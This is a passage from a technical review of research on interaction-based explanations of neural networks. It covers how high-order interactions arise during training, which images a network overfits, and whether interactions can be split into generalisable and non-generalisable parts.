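At σ² = 0.1, the pair has reached only 0.23 of its final effect, whereas a single-patch interaction with a final effect of 1 would have reached 0.55. The two patches also acquire effects of their own, which grow and then vanish as the noise falls.

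Ren and colleagues prove the formula for ŵ. They also prove that the rows of M for sets of the same order have the same length. Their main conclusion about order is that the row for a lower-order set is longer than the row for a higher-order one, and that the ratio of their lengths decreases as noise falls. They support this conclusion with numerical calculations for several values of n but do not prove it.

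The theory accounts for the first phase less directly, because its formula describes the interactions at the end of that phase but not how the network reaches them. A network with random weights does not start at the solution for any noise level. Ren and colleagues interpret the first phase as the network's movement from its initial random interactions to the solution for high noise. In the second phase, the solution itself moves as the noise falls.

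#### How well does the theory predict training?

Ren and colleagues found that the formula closely matched the measured distributions over orders at different epochs. But they took w* from the finished network and chose the σ² that gave the best match at each epoch. The final interactions and one fitted number per epoch are therefore enough to reproduce the intermediate shapes, but not to predict when they will occur. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know exactly how σ² relates to the course of training. Measuring the noise separately, for instance from the variation between nearby checkpoints, would make the test much stronger.

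The shrinking of high orders also depends on the assumption that noise grows in proportion to the weights. Ren and colleagues derive the factor 2^|T| from errors in the network's outputs, which change the interaction of T by an amount with variance 2^|T| σ², whatever the size of the interaction. Dividing by w_T turns this into an error in J_T with variance 2^|T| σ²/w_T², but Ren and colleagues leave out the division by w_T² to simplify the proof. If the errors stayed the same size whatever the weights were, they would add a constant to the loss and would not shrink any of the interactions.

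The assumption also differs from the one behind the binomial law, which Ren and colleagues accept as the explanation of the initial spindle. That law requires interactions to have equal variance at every order, but the variance of their own noise doubles with each order. Both assumptions could be true if the nature of the noise changes during training, but the theory does not include such a change.

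Finally, the regression gives equal weight to all masked samples, whereas image classifiers normally train on complete pictures. Ren and colleagues point out that the target w* contains whatever the finished network has learned, including overfitted interactions. The theory describes when complex interactions appear, but not whether they generalise.

### Why are high-order interactions hard to learn?

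Zhou and colleagues studied how a network learns a single interaction in a much simpler setting. They trained a five-layer network on all 1,024 strings of ten zeros and ones. The target was the product of m chosen digits, which is 1 if all of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. A network that has learned this target perfectly has one AND interaction of order m and no others.

The network usually learned the interaction directly when m was small. When m was large, it took a detour, learning low-order interactions first, then higher-order ones, and only later removing the low-order effects that did not belong to the target. The temporary single-patch effects in the two-patch example above follow the same pattern, so the noise formula reproduces a detour even though Ren and colleagues designed it for a different purpose.

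The loss function offers a simpler explanation, which needs no noise. Write each digit z as (1 + s)/2, where s is 1 or −1. The product of m digits then expands into 2^m terms of equal size, which are uncorrelated over the full set of inputs. One term is a constant and does not vary. Of the remaining 2^m − 1 terms, m involve a single digit and just one involves all m digits. First-order effects can therefore fit m/(2^m − 1) of the variation in the target, and effects of all orders below m can fit everything except 1/(2^m − 1):

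| Order of the target | Inputs with target 1, out of 1,024 | Variation that first-order effects can fit | Variation that all orders below the target can fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 128 | 43% | 86% |
| 5 | 32 | 16% | 97% |
| 8 | 4 | 3% | 99.6% |

For a target of order eight, a mixture of lower-order effects can account for 99.6% of the variation, and only the remaining 0.4% requires the true interaction. A network that reduces its loss step by step may well learn the lower-order effects first.

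Zhou and colleagues infer from the detour that high-order interactions are less likely to generalise. The experiment cannot test this because its training data contain every possible input, leaving no unseen inputs to test on. It shows only that such interactions take longer to learn. This result may not fully apply to photographs, because the network trained on every combination of zeros and ones equally often, while image classifiers rarely train on pictures with missing patches.

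In *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts*, Liu, Deng and colleagues study real datasets and give a different reason. They treat each interaction as a feature that the network can use in a regression. The less a feature's value varies across pictures of the same class, the easier it is to use. Their theoretical argument is again that high-order interactions are more sensitive to input noise.

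Liu and colleagues tested this by dividing the average effect of each interaction within a class by its standard deviation across pictures. They tracked this measure of consistency in six image classifiers and two networks for tabular data. Low-order interactions were usually more consistent than high-order ones at every epoch. They also came to resemble those of the finished network earlier, which suggests that the networks learned them first.

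In photographs, some of this difference may arise because a patch position does not always show the same part of the object. If each position shows its usual part in half of the pictures, independently of the other positions, six positions all show their usual parts in only 1.6% of pictures. The results for tabular data do not have this problem. An effect that appears early but keeps changing will also look as if the network learned it late, as in the similar comparison for wrong labels.

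Liu and colleagues connect their results with earlier findings about what networks learn first. Networks fit real images before they fit white noise with random labels. They correctly classify examples that simpler models can also handle before harder ones, and they learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. Liu and colleagues attribute all three findings to the difficulty of learning high-order interactions. This explanation is plausible, but the earlier experiments did not measure interactions, and a general preference for simple functions could equally cause the preference for low-order interactions.

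### Late improvements: grokking and double descent

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but performs poorly on unseen data until much later, when its test accuracy rises sharply. In double descent, test loss falls, rises and then falls again as training continues or as network size increases. Both are hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the phases, in which late training adds mostly complex interactions that do not generalise to unseen data.

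The experiments that found two or three phases do not settle this question, because they use standard classification datasets and because test loss stays level or rises in the last phase that He and colleagues describe. The account still has implications for both cases, but they depend on whether it is stated in terms of order or transfer.

Researchers often study grokking with addition that wraps around, as on a clock. With the numbers from 0 to 96, for example, 96 + 3 gives 2. The two numbers being added are the input variables. If masking removes all information about either one, every answer is equally likely, so a network's confidence in the right answer appears almost entirely as a second-order interaction. This is true whether the network has memorised the answer or learned the rule. The distribution over orders would therefore hardly change during grokking, even as test accuracy rose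 from near chance to near perfect.

The transfer test could detect the change if the reference network trains on a different set of number pairs. While both networks only memorise, the reference network should not systematically favour the right answer for a pair from the target network's training set, so the interaction fails to transfer. The interaction transfers once both networks have learned the rule, so grokking should appear as a late rise in the share of interaction strength that transfers. This would be a fourth phase after the three that He and colleagues describe.

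Test accuracy could improve even while the order of a network's interactions rises. In the earlier task of telling whether ten digits contain an odd or even number of ones, the correct rule is itself a tenth-order interaction. A network might first memorise its training strings with the help of misleading low-order effects, then replace these effects with the rule. It would then generalise better as its interactions became more complex. An early-stopping rule based on order, like the one Ren and colleagues suggest for individual hard samples, would stop training too soon.

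Double descent during training would also test the noise theory, which holds that falling noise shifts the balance steadily towards higher orders and never back. If test loss fell a second time because the network had dropped its complex interactions, falling noise could not explain it. If the complex interactions remained but began to transfer, or their errors began to cancel on new pictures, the theory could still be right, but the link between order and overfitting would not hold. Researchers could distinguish these cases by extracting interactions before, at and after the peak in test loss, and reporting the absolute strength of those that transfer and those that do not at each order. Reporting only the share that transfers would not be enough, because it could rise through either a gain in transferable strength or a loss of the rest.

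## Why does a network overfit some images and not others?

Whether a network overfits an image seems to depend on both the network and the image. Two classifiers with similar accuracy can rely on complicated interactions for different images. In experiments from February 2025, Zhang and colleagues traced the difference mainly to the low layers, which process the image first. But their experiments were small, and some of the agreement they found between networks may come from how they masked the images.

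### Confusing samples

Studies of training usually report interaction strength averaged over many images. This average would be about the same whether every image gained a few complex interactions or a few images gained many.

The 2025 study examined pictures individually and found that, for most of them, the network keeps relying on simple interactions even while it overfits. For a minority, it comes to rely on high-order interactions, whose positive and negative effects largely cancel. Zhang and colleagues call the pictures in this minority "confusing samples".

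"Overfitting an image" has a slightly unusual meaning here, because the confusing samples are test pictures, which the network never trained on and so cannot have memorised. The network responds to such a picture with interactions it learned while fitting details of other pictures, and most of these interactions do not carry over to a second network.

### The average order of an image

To compare pictures, Zhang and colleagues reduce the interactions of each one to a single number, the average order weighted by strength:

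average order = Σ |S| × |I(S)| / Σ |I(S)|

Both sums run over the image's AND and OR interactions. A strong interaction among five patches raises the average more than a weak one, regardless of the sign of its effect.

The table compares the three-patch bird from earlier with an invented picture B, for which a network relies on many fifth-order effects. The network's output is 0 for both pictures when they are fully masked.

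| | Bird | Picture B |
|---|---|---|
| First-order effects | +1.7 | +1.8 |
| Second-order effects | +1.5 | none |
| Third-order effects | −0.4 | none |
| Fifth-order effects | none | +4.0 and −3.0 |
| Output (sum of effects) | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Total strength | 3.6 | 8.8 |
| Average order | 5.9/3.6 = 1.6 | 36.8/8.8 = 4.2 |

The network gives both pictures a log odds of 2.8, so its confidence (94%) and its loss are the same for each. Only the interactions show that the output for picture B depends on a balance between large opposing effects. If a small change in the picture removed a quarter of the positive fifth-order effects but none of the negative ones, the output would fall from 2.8 to 1.8.

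Average order does not measure that balance. If all the fifth-order effects in picture B were positive, its average order would still be 4.2, but its output would be 8.8. Dividing the output by the total strength would capture the cancellation, giving 0.78 for the bird and 0.32 for the original picture B. A confusing sample has both a high average order and strong cancellation, but the experiments below rely mostly on average order.

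### Confusing images and hard images

A hard image is one with a high loss. Zhang and colleagues describe two kinds of mismatch between hard images and confusing ones.

Some hard images have few interactions of any kind. The network extracts almost no useful information from them, so its output stays close to its output for a fully masked image. If that output gives ten classes equal probability, the true class has a probability of about 0.1 and the loss is about 2.3. The loss is high because evidence is missing, not because of complex interactions. The average order is also hard to interpret for these images, because it is a ratio of two small numbers and a single weak effect can shift it.

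The opposite mismatch occurs when the network confidently classifies an image using many interactions, some of which offset each other, as in picture B. A test based on loss would label this image easy.

The hard images in the comparison included some that the researchers had deliberately relabelled. A clear photograph of a cat labelled "truck" has a high loss because of its label, though the photograph itself may be simple. The mismatches therefore show that loss and interaction complexity are different quantities, but they don't show how often the two diverge in ordinary data.

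### What decides which images are confusing?

How complex a picture is seems to depend on the network as well as the picture. Zhang and colleagues computed the average order of each picture in two networks and plotted one against the other. When the networks had started from different random weights, their confusing pictures were largely different, even though they performed similarly.

They then varied the low and higher layers separately, counting the first nine layers of ResNet-56 as low. Networks with the same low layers tended to share confusing samples even when their higher layers differed, while networks with different low layers had different confusing samples. Architecture also mattered much less than the low layers.

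Training data could also affect which images a network overfits, since different images contain different details to memorise. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on disjoint sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Networks that shared low layers still tended to have the same confusing samples, although they had no training images in common at this stage.

Sharing only the first layer was enough to make the sets similar. This is surprising, because the first layer of a standard ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10 has only 432 of the network's roughly 850,000 weights. Each of its filters covers three by three pixels and can detect little more than edges and colours.

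A plausible explanation is that the network's first filters suit some images better than others. Higher layers can use only what the low layers pass on. If the first filters respond strongly to the colour of a bird's beak, one patch may be enough to recognise the species. If they barely respond to that colour, the network may have to combine weak evidence from many patches. A network with different filters would have the same difficulty with a different bird.

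### How strong is the evidence for the low layers?

The shared low layers came from trained networks, so they carried over what the first network had learned about the images, along with any effect of its random starting weights. The experiments support the claim that trained low layers influence which images are confusing. To test whether the random starting weights determine this, one would have to give two networks the same initial low layers, train all the layers of both, and check whether the confusing images still matched.

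Two networks with identical starting weights might still overfit different images. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that extremely small perturbations early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, though this sensitivity fades rapidly as training continues. Copying low layers from a trained network skips this early period and preserves what those layers happened to learn in the first run. A useful control would train two networks from the same starting weights but show them the training images in a different order. If their confusing samples differed as much as those of networks with different starting weights, the differences would be due to the randomness of training in general.

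The copied layers also complicate the experiment with disjoint data. If those layers had been trained on images outside the two small sets, the networks did not learn from entirely separate data. The higher layers also had little to learn from, since 1,000 images is only 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or about 100 per class. The low layers may therefore matter more here than they would in normal training.

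Most of the experiments also used adversarial training. Zhou and colleagues found weaker high-order interactions in classes with adversarial training, so ordinary networks may have more confusing samples or a less clear division between confusing and simple ones.

#### Small samples and scatter plots

The evidence is mainly scatter plots, typically of about 50 images. A plot can show a strong relationship, but readers have to judge the strength of a weaker one by eye. If the average orders in two networks had a correlation of 0.5 across 50 images, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.26 to 0.68. Two plots would therefore have to differ greatly to establish that one pair of networks agrees more than another.

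Noise also lowers the correlation. If half of the variation in average order came from extraction errors, two networks with the same underlying orders would correlate at only 0.5. Noise could therefore make networks with different starting weights appear to disagree more than they do. It would not explain why sharing low layers increases agreement, unless sharing them also reduced the errors or made the errors similar across networks.

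Counting the overlap would be an easy addition. If the ten images with the highest average order in each network were classed as confusing, two unrelated networks would share two of them on average, and five or more only about 2% of the time.

#### Masking the same features

Zhang and colleagues' method of masking the pictures is a more serious problem. They divided the low layers' output features into a 5×5 grid, chose ten blocks at random as input variables, and masked a block by setting its features to 0. The higher layers of two networks therefore receive the same 1,024 masked versions of each picture if the networks share low layers, but different versions if they don't.

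This could produce agreement by itself. A value of 0 may be normal for one set of features and very unusual for another. Suppose that one network's low layers respond strongly to blue sky and another's hardly respond to it. Setting a sky block to 0 then leaves an unusual gap in the first network's features but barely changes the second's. If the higher layers respond to such gaps in complicated ways, a picture with a lot of sky will have a high average order in the first network and in any network that copies its low layers.

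Information also leaks heavily between neighbouring blocks here. After nine layers with three-by-three filters, each feature can draw on an area 19 pixels wide, while a block one fifth the width of a CIFAR-10 image is only about six pixels wide. How much of a masked block's content remains in the surrounding features depends on the low layers.

This objection applies less to the finding about the first layer if the masking takes place deeper in the network. The networks then have different layers between the shared one and the masked features, so their masked features are no longer identical. Masking patches of the original photograph would be a direct check. Every network would then process the same masked pictures whether or not it shared any layers, so the masking could not explain any extra agreement among networks with shared low layers.

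The random choice of blocks is a smaller concern. If two networks use the same ten blocks, they agree more because what the blocks cover varies from picture to picture, but this happens whether or not the networks share low layers.

### Do networks agree about which images are difficult?

Research on difficulty has found more agreement between networks than Zhang and colleagues found for confusing samples. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 40 ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and scored the training images in several ways, including by average loss during training and by how often a network misclassified an image it had earlier classified correctly. Once averaged over runs, these scores mostly measured the same thing, with a single common component accounting for about 85% of their variation.

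Individual runs were much less reliable, especially for difficult images, but averages over several runs agreed well about which images were difficult. When Kwok and colleagues averaged scores over five runs and divided the images into an easier and a harder half, a second set of five runs put 5% to 20% of the images in the other half, compared with about 50% for random divisions.

Zhang and colleagues calculate average order from one network at a time, so run-to-run noise might partly explain why the confusing images differ between networks. Averaging over many networks would then reveal images that are usually confusing. If a fifth of the images were confusing in each of ten networks and the sets were unrelated, only about 6 images in 1,000 would be confusing in six or more networks. A much larger number would show that the image matters too.

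Architecture had a clear effect on some images in the study by Kwok and colleagues. For most of their scores, the eight most sensitive images were enough to distinguish every VGG-16 from every ResNet-20 in the test. This is compatible with the small effect of architecture on confusing samples, because a statistical test over many runs can detect consistent differences too small to see in a scatter plot of 50 images.

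The agreement is more extreme for medical images. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five architectures to recognise skin diseases and tested each image on networks that had not trained on it. All five misclassified the same 823 images. To find out how many to expect by chance, they shuffled each network's errors among the images 100,000 times, which usually left between 0 and 3 images that all five got wrong. Dermatologists also struggled with these images, and their diagnoses matched the label for 29.6% of a sample, compared with 66.2% for images that all the networks had classified correctly. Some of the difficult images were blurred.

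The five networks had different architectures and therefore different low-layer weights, although all had first trained on ImageNet. Such a large overlap would be unlikely if low layers largely determined which images were hard. The result is compatible with the claim about confusing samples, because a blurred image may be hard for the first of the two reasons above, that it contains few interactions the network can use.

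*Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) shows that different vision models represent an image most similarly when they also agree in their decisions on it. Networks thus have more room to differ on hard images, so many of the network-specific confusing samples are probably among them. Testing this would require average orders and difficulty scores for the same images.

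### Memorisation of individual images

Difficulty is not the same as memorisation. A common measure of memorisation, due to Vitaly Feldman, asks how much a training image helps a network to classify that same image:

memorisation = P(correct if the image is in the training set) − P(correct if it is left out)

If networks classify a photograph correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 30% of the time otherwise, its score is the difference, 0.65. An easy photograph scores near 0 because networks get it right in both cases, and so does one they get wrong in both cases.

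Estimating the score takes thousands of networks, so Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026), in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, looked for a substitute that needs only one. For each CIFAR-100 training image, they measured how well the outputs for other images of its class surround its own output, relative to the outputs for all classes. They compared the result from a single ResNet-50 with existing memorisation scores from 4,000 other ResNet-50s:

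| Measure from one network | Rank correlation with memorisation (absolute value) | Overlap among the 500 most memorised images |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.507 | 3.8% |
| Position among other outputs | 0.763 | 17.6% |

With 50,000 images, the overlap expected by chance is 1%. The correlation of 0.763 indicates that memorisation is partly a property of the image and the dataset, since one network can be used to predict an average over thousands of others. But the overlap is low for the most memorised images, which are the closest counterpart to confusing samples. Networks could therefore agree on the broad ranking but differ on the most extreme cases, though an imperfect measure would also lower the overlap.

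The weak result for loss supports the distinction Zhang and colleagues draw between confusing images and hard ones. The support is limited, because this network classified all its training images correctly and their losses differed little.

*Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026) provides the closest parallel to confusing samples that vary from network to network. Attri and Guth trained 20 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, first with the true labels and then with one fixed set of random labels. With true labels, the networks made similar predictions on test images. With random labels, the networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images they were more confident and disagreed more. Across starting weights, their predictions for a given test image were spread evenly over the ten classes.

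The effect of what a network memorises on its response to new pictures can thus depend on its starting weights, while the effect of what it learns from true labels hardly does. This fits the idea that simple interactions are common to many networks and complex ones are specific to each. Similar predictions from networks trained on true labels are also consistent with this idea, because interactions that offset one another may differ greatly between two networks and still add up to nearly the same output.

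Attri and Guth did not test whether the differences come from the low layers, but their method could be used to do so. One could give several networks the same low layers, train the rest on the same random labels, and see whether their predictions on test images become more alike. This would test the influence of the low layers without masking, because it compares predictions for complete images.

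## Can the two kinds of interaction be separated by their distribution over orders?

The tests described so far need something besides the network, such as a second network or averages over unseen pictures. In February 2025, Cheng and colleagues proposed a less demanding method. They add up a network's interactions at each order, fit a curve to the totals, and divide the curve into a part that generalises and a part that doesn't. The curve fits well, but other ways of dividing the totals also fit well. Most of the evidence comes from adding noise to a network rather than from overfitting it.

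### The hypothesis

The method keeps positive and negative effects apart. At each order m, it uses two totals:

A⁺(m) = Σ over |S|=m of [max(I_and(S), 0) + max(I_or(S), 0)]

A⁻(m) = Σ over |S|=m of [max(−I_and(S), 0) + max(−I_or(S), 0)]

In the three-patch bird, A⁺(1) is 1.7, A⁺(2) is 1.5, A⁻(3) is 0.4 and the rest are zero. A picture with ten variables has 20 such totals.

Cheng and colleagues propose that the strength of generalisable interactions falls as order rises (a decay-shaped distribution), while the strength of non-generalisable ones peaks at middle orders (a spindle-shaped distribution). This is a stronger claim than the finding that complex interactions generalise worse, which would also hold if non-generalisable interactions were concentrated at the highest orders or had the same strength at every order.

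### The spindle part

The formula for the spindle starts from the binomial law for untrained networks, in which strength at order m is proportional to (n choose m). In a trained network, some variables may not interact with the others, so Cheng and colleagues replace n with an effective number of variables, αn. This need not be a whole number, so they write the binomial coefficient with the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions (for whole numbers, Γ(k+1) = k!):

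spindle(m) = β × Γ(αn + 1) / [Γ(m + 1) × Γ(αn − m + 1)]

The parameter β sets the overall size of the strengths. With ten variables and α = 0.6, the strengths at orders one to six are proportional to 6, 15, 20, 15, 6 and 1, and those at higher orders are zero. Lowering α from 1 to 0.6 moves the peak from order five to order three. The formula has a small flaw when αn isn't a whole number, because it can then give a negative strength, which is impossible. For example, if αn is 6.5, the formula gives −0.013β at order eight.

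The spindle's positive and negative effects are equally strong, so they cancel in the output for the complete picture. This cancellation is reasonable for the test pictures from which Cheng and colleagues extract their interactions. It can't be right for a picture the network has memorised, because memorised interactions lower the training loss only if they raise the score of that picture's label.

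### The decay part

The decay part starts from the interactions of the fully trained network, which may already be overfitted. It applies the noise matrix M from the theory of training, with a noise level δ, to shrink high-order interactions more than low-order ones. It then sums the results by order and sign and multiplies each sum by a constant γ. This γ is unrelated to the γ_T that divides outputs between AND and OR effects during extraction.

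Cheng and colleagues used values of δ up to 0.001. If δ is the variance σ² in the earlier formula, that seems tiny, since a variance of 0.001 left 97% of a fifth-order interaction in the simplified case where all its variables are always visible. But the full calculation covers all 1,024 masked samples, and a given set of five variables is completely visible in only one sample in 32. Getting such an interaction right improves the fit very little, so the penalty on it has much more influence. Solving the full equations for ten variables and a single final interaction gives:

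| Order of the interaction | Share of its effect that remains at δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 0.05% |

Even this small amount of noise therefore removes nearly everything at high orders.

### Fitting the four parameters

The fit minimises, over α, β, γ and δ, the sum of squared differences between the 2n measured totals and the sum of the two parts. For fixed α and δ, the model is linear in β and γ, so two equations determine their best values. One can then repeat this for other values of α and δ and keep the best result.

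The next table shows one such step for an invented four-variable network. The decay column lists the strengths left after shrinkage at a chosen δ, and the spindle column lists the binomial coefficients for α = 1.

| Total | Measured | Decay shape | Spindle shape | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, order 1 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Positive, order 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Positive, order 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
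| Positive, order 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Negative, order 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Negative, order 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Negative, order 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Negative, order 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Least squares gives the equations

79γ + 68β = 113

68γ + 138β = 137

The coefficients are sums of products of the columns. For example, 79 is the sum of the squared decay values, and 113 is the sum of each decay value times the corresponding measured value. The solution is γ = 1 and β = 0.5. The fitted totals are off only for the two fourth-order values, each by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.5. The decay part and the spindle part each have a total strength of 15, so by this method, half of the network's interaction strength would count as not generalising.

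### The experiments

Cheng and colleagues first checked whether features that do not generalise produce a spindle. As substitutes for such features, they added Gaussian noise to the weights of a trained network in one experiment and an adversarial perturbation to the picture in another. They calculated how much each interaction had changed and added up the changes by order and sign. The networks were ResNet-20, VGG-11 and VGG-16, and the datasets were handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and bird photographs.

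The changes formed a spindle in both experiments, and the spindle grew with the disturbance. The gamma-function formula matched its shape well. When they fitted all four parameters to the disturbed networks and pictures, the spindle part grew with the noise, while the decay part hardly changed. They plot the residuals, the absolute differences between fitted and measured totals, which look small, but they report no numerical measure of the fit and don't compare the formula with other curves.

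They also followed VGG-11, VGG-16, AlexNet and a BERT language model through training, using 50 test samples for each. For the image networks, they masked blocks of an early feature map with zeros, although the main text of the paper describes patches filled with the average colour. In the fits, the initial spindle faded and the decay part grew until a gap opened between training and test loss, after which a spindle reappeared. The BERT model instead started with mostly very low-order interactions, which Cheng and colleagues suggest it had already learned in its earlier training on a large body of text.

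### Noise as a substitute for overfitting

The noise experiments could have turned out differently. A disturbance that raised every output by 10% would have raised every interaction by 10%, and the changes would have had the same decay shape as the network's own interactions. The fit also correctly assigned a disturbance of known origin to the spindle part.

Still, an irregular disturbance is very likely to produce a spindle. Ten variables form 45 pairs, so the total change at order two will exceed the total at order one unless the average change per interaction is at least 4.5 times smaller at order two. If the changes are about equal in size at all orders, the totals follow the binomial law.

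The link between the noise and overfitting is less clear. Random noise in the weights normally makes predictions worse on both training and test pictures, whereas an overfitted network does better on its training pictures. Cheng and colleagues argue that an overfitted interaction is useful for very few pictures and acts like noise on all the others. This is plausible and agrees with He and colleagues' finding that the spindle in an untrained network mostly fails to transfer. But the experiments rely on the link between noise and overfitting without testing it. One could test it directly by overfitting a network on purpose and checking whether the interactions in its spindle part fail to transfer.

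The perturbed pictures are an even weaker substitute, because the network's weights stay the same. The formula for the perturbation shifts each pixel in the direction that raises the log odds of the true class, whereas an attack would lower them. This may be a misprint, but if the experiment followed the formula, the perturbation made the pictures easier to classify.

Finally, the measure counts every change as a newly emerged interaction. If noise reduced the beak's effect from 1.0 to 0.3, the measure would record 0.7 of new first-order strength, although the effect had only weakened.

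### The spindle late in training

The experiment on late training is closer to real overfitting, especially because Cheng and colleagues mislabelled a few of the training pictures to increase the overfitting. For each order, they subtracted the interaction strength when the loss gap opened from the strength later in training. The absolute values of these differences formed a spindle shape across the orders.

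Some of that shape probably comes from how they scaled the totals. A network's outputs grow during training, so they divided the strengths at each point in training by the total first-order strength at that point. The scaled first-order total, positive and negative together, is then always 1. However much first-order strength the network gains, the only difference that can appear at order one is a shift between positive and negative effects. An invented example shows the consequence:

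| Order | Strength when the gap opens | Strength later | Actual increase | Difference after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 14 | 9 | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 |

The actual increase is decay-shaped, but the scaled difference is spindle-shaped and peaks at order three. The real networks may have gained a true spindle, but we can't tell from this measurement whether they did. Taking absolute values is also a problem, because an order that weakens then counts as having gained new interactions.

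Comparing individual interactions avoids both problems. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues did this for language models during fine-tuning, which is further training on a specialised dataset. At each step, they listed the interactions that had not been present continuously since the start. After a short early stage, often within the first 1,000 steps, there gradually emerged many high-order interactions that largely cancelled each other, and the gap between training and test loss grew. The interactions that lasted from the start were mostly low-order. This supports the general idea that late training adds complex, offsetting interactions, but fine-tuning a language model is quite different from training an image classifier from random weights.

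### More than one split can fit

A good fit shows that the two parts together can reproduce the measured totals, but not that the network's interactions divide that way, because a different pair of parts might fit equally well.

Such an alternative always exists for the fully trained network. Suppose the invented four-variable network supplies the interactions for the decay part. Ren and colleagues proved that the noise matrix leaves these interactions unchanged when the noise is zero. With δ = 0, γ = 1 and β = 0, the decay part therefore equals the measured distribution exactly, and the squared error falls from 0.5 to 0. A least-squares fit would give this solution, which has no spindle and would classify every interaction in an overfitted network as generalisable.

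Finding a spindle in the fully trained network therefore requires keeping δ away from zero, and the chosen minimum affects the spindle's size. Cheng and colleagues write that a large enough δ removes the offsetting high-order interactions, but the limit they report, 0.001, is an upper limit, so it allows δ to be zero.

In their appendix, they tested the noise matrix by fitting the decay part alone to the distributions at three points in the overfitting phase, and found that it matched well. This phase can therefore be described either as a spindle of non-generalisable interactions growing beside a decay-shaped part, or as high-order interactions growing because the noise falls, with no spindle. Comparing the residuals of the two models would show how much the spindle improves the fit, although the model with the spindle has two more parameters and so should fit at least as well anyway.

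The model is also more complex than its four parameters suggest. The decay part takes its basic shape from the measured interactions of the fully trained network, up to 2,046 effects per picture, and the parameters δ and γ only adjust that shape. A close match to the same network at a nearby point in training is therefore less impressive than it would be if the model used only four numbers.

### Comparison with the transfer test

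The split makes a prediction that researchers could check against a reference network. At each order, the share of strength that transfers should equal the decay part divided by the sum of both parts. For the invented network this gives:

| Order | Predicted transfer, positive effects | Predicted transfer, negative effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

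In the model, negative effects transfer less because the spindle part is equally strong for both signs, while the decay part is mostly positive. Negative effects also transferred less in the VGG-16 networks of Zhang and colleagues. This supports the model, though chance agreement on signs could also produce the difference.

The rates by order are harder to reconcile with a full binomial spindle, because too much strength fails to transfer at order one. Zhang and colleagues report a first-order rate above 70%, taken here as exactly 70%, and the sixth-order rate is 32.75%. If the transferable strength is decay-shaped, it is smaller at order six than at order one, so the total strength at order six is at most 0.70/0.3275 = 2.1 times the total at order one. The strength that fails to transfer is then at most 4.8 times as large at order six as at order one. But ten variables form 210 sets of six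 and only 10 sets of one, so the binomial law requires it to be 21 times as large.

A smaller α can solve this problem. With an effective number of eight variables, the ratio falls from 21 to 3.5, and any ratio up to about 8.3 would be compatible with the rates. The hypothesis therefore passes this comparison, partly because its shape is adjustable. A much stricter test would be to fit the split to these VGG-16 networks and compare the predicted rates with the measured ones at all ten orders.

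Li and colleagues found that generalisable interactions are concentrated at orders one to three. This supports the decay shape more directly because they tested each interaction for transfer, though valid interactions can also fail that test.

Their pruning experiments also bear on the spindle. They removed weights from a ResNet-56 and a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10, and measured how far the interactions that disappeared had cancelled each other:

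κ = 1 − |Σ I(S)| / Σ |I(S)|

κ is 1 if the positive and negative effects cancel completely and 0 if they all have the same sign. Test accuracy stayed at about 92.1% until pruning had removed 14.6% of the weights in ResNet-56 and 59.8% in VGG-19. Up to then, most interactions that disappeared were high-order, often with a spindle-shaped distribution, and κ was about 0.96.

This evidence is better than the noise experiments in one respect, because these interactions came from the trained network and not from added noise. Test accuracy evidently did not depend on them. But with κ at 0.96, their net effect on the output was only 4% of their total strength, so losing them all at once would have changed few predictions even if some of them generalised well individually.

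### What the split leaves open about single interactions

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their theory describes only a general trend. They cannot guarantee that every interaction in the decay part generalises or that every interaction in the spindle part fails to.

The fit uses only totals, so it does not assign any particular interaction to either part. In the invented network, it splits the positive second-order strength of 6 into 3 for the decay part and 3 for the spindle. Four variables form six pairs, each with a possible AND and OR effect, and the fit does not identify which of these twelve effects make up the generalisable half. Some may not belong wholly to one half, since He and colleagues found no clear boundary between generalisable and non-generalisable interactions.

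The split could still give a rough estimate, during training, of how much of a network's interaction strength is unlikely to generalise, but researchers would first have to measure its accuracy against a reference network. To remove the non-generalisable interactions from a network's output and see whether the loss gap closes, they would still have to test each interaction individually.

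## Would another definition of interaction give the same picture?

Another definition would change parts of the picture, most obviously at middle complexity. Zhou and colleagues counted the salient AND interactions in several image classifiers and small tabular networks, and found more of middle complexity than of low or high complexity. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) reported that networks usually fail to learn interactions of middle complexity. The two results need not conflict, because the papers measure different kinds of interaction.

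### Pairs of patches in context

Deng and colleagues ask how the joint effect of two variables i and j depends on what else is visible. For a set S of other visible variables, the context, the joint effect is

Δv(i, j, S) = v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j}) + v(S)

where v(S) is short for v(x_S). Averaging this over all contexts of m variables gives the pairwise interaction I^(m)(i, j). Deng and colleagues call m the order, but "context size" is a less confusing name.

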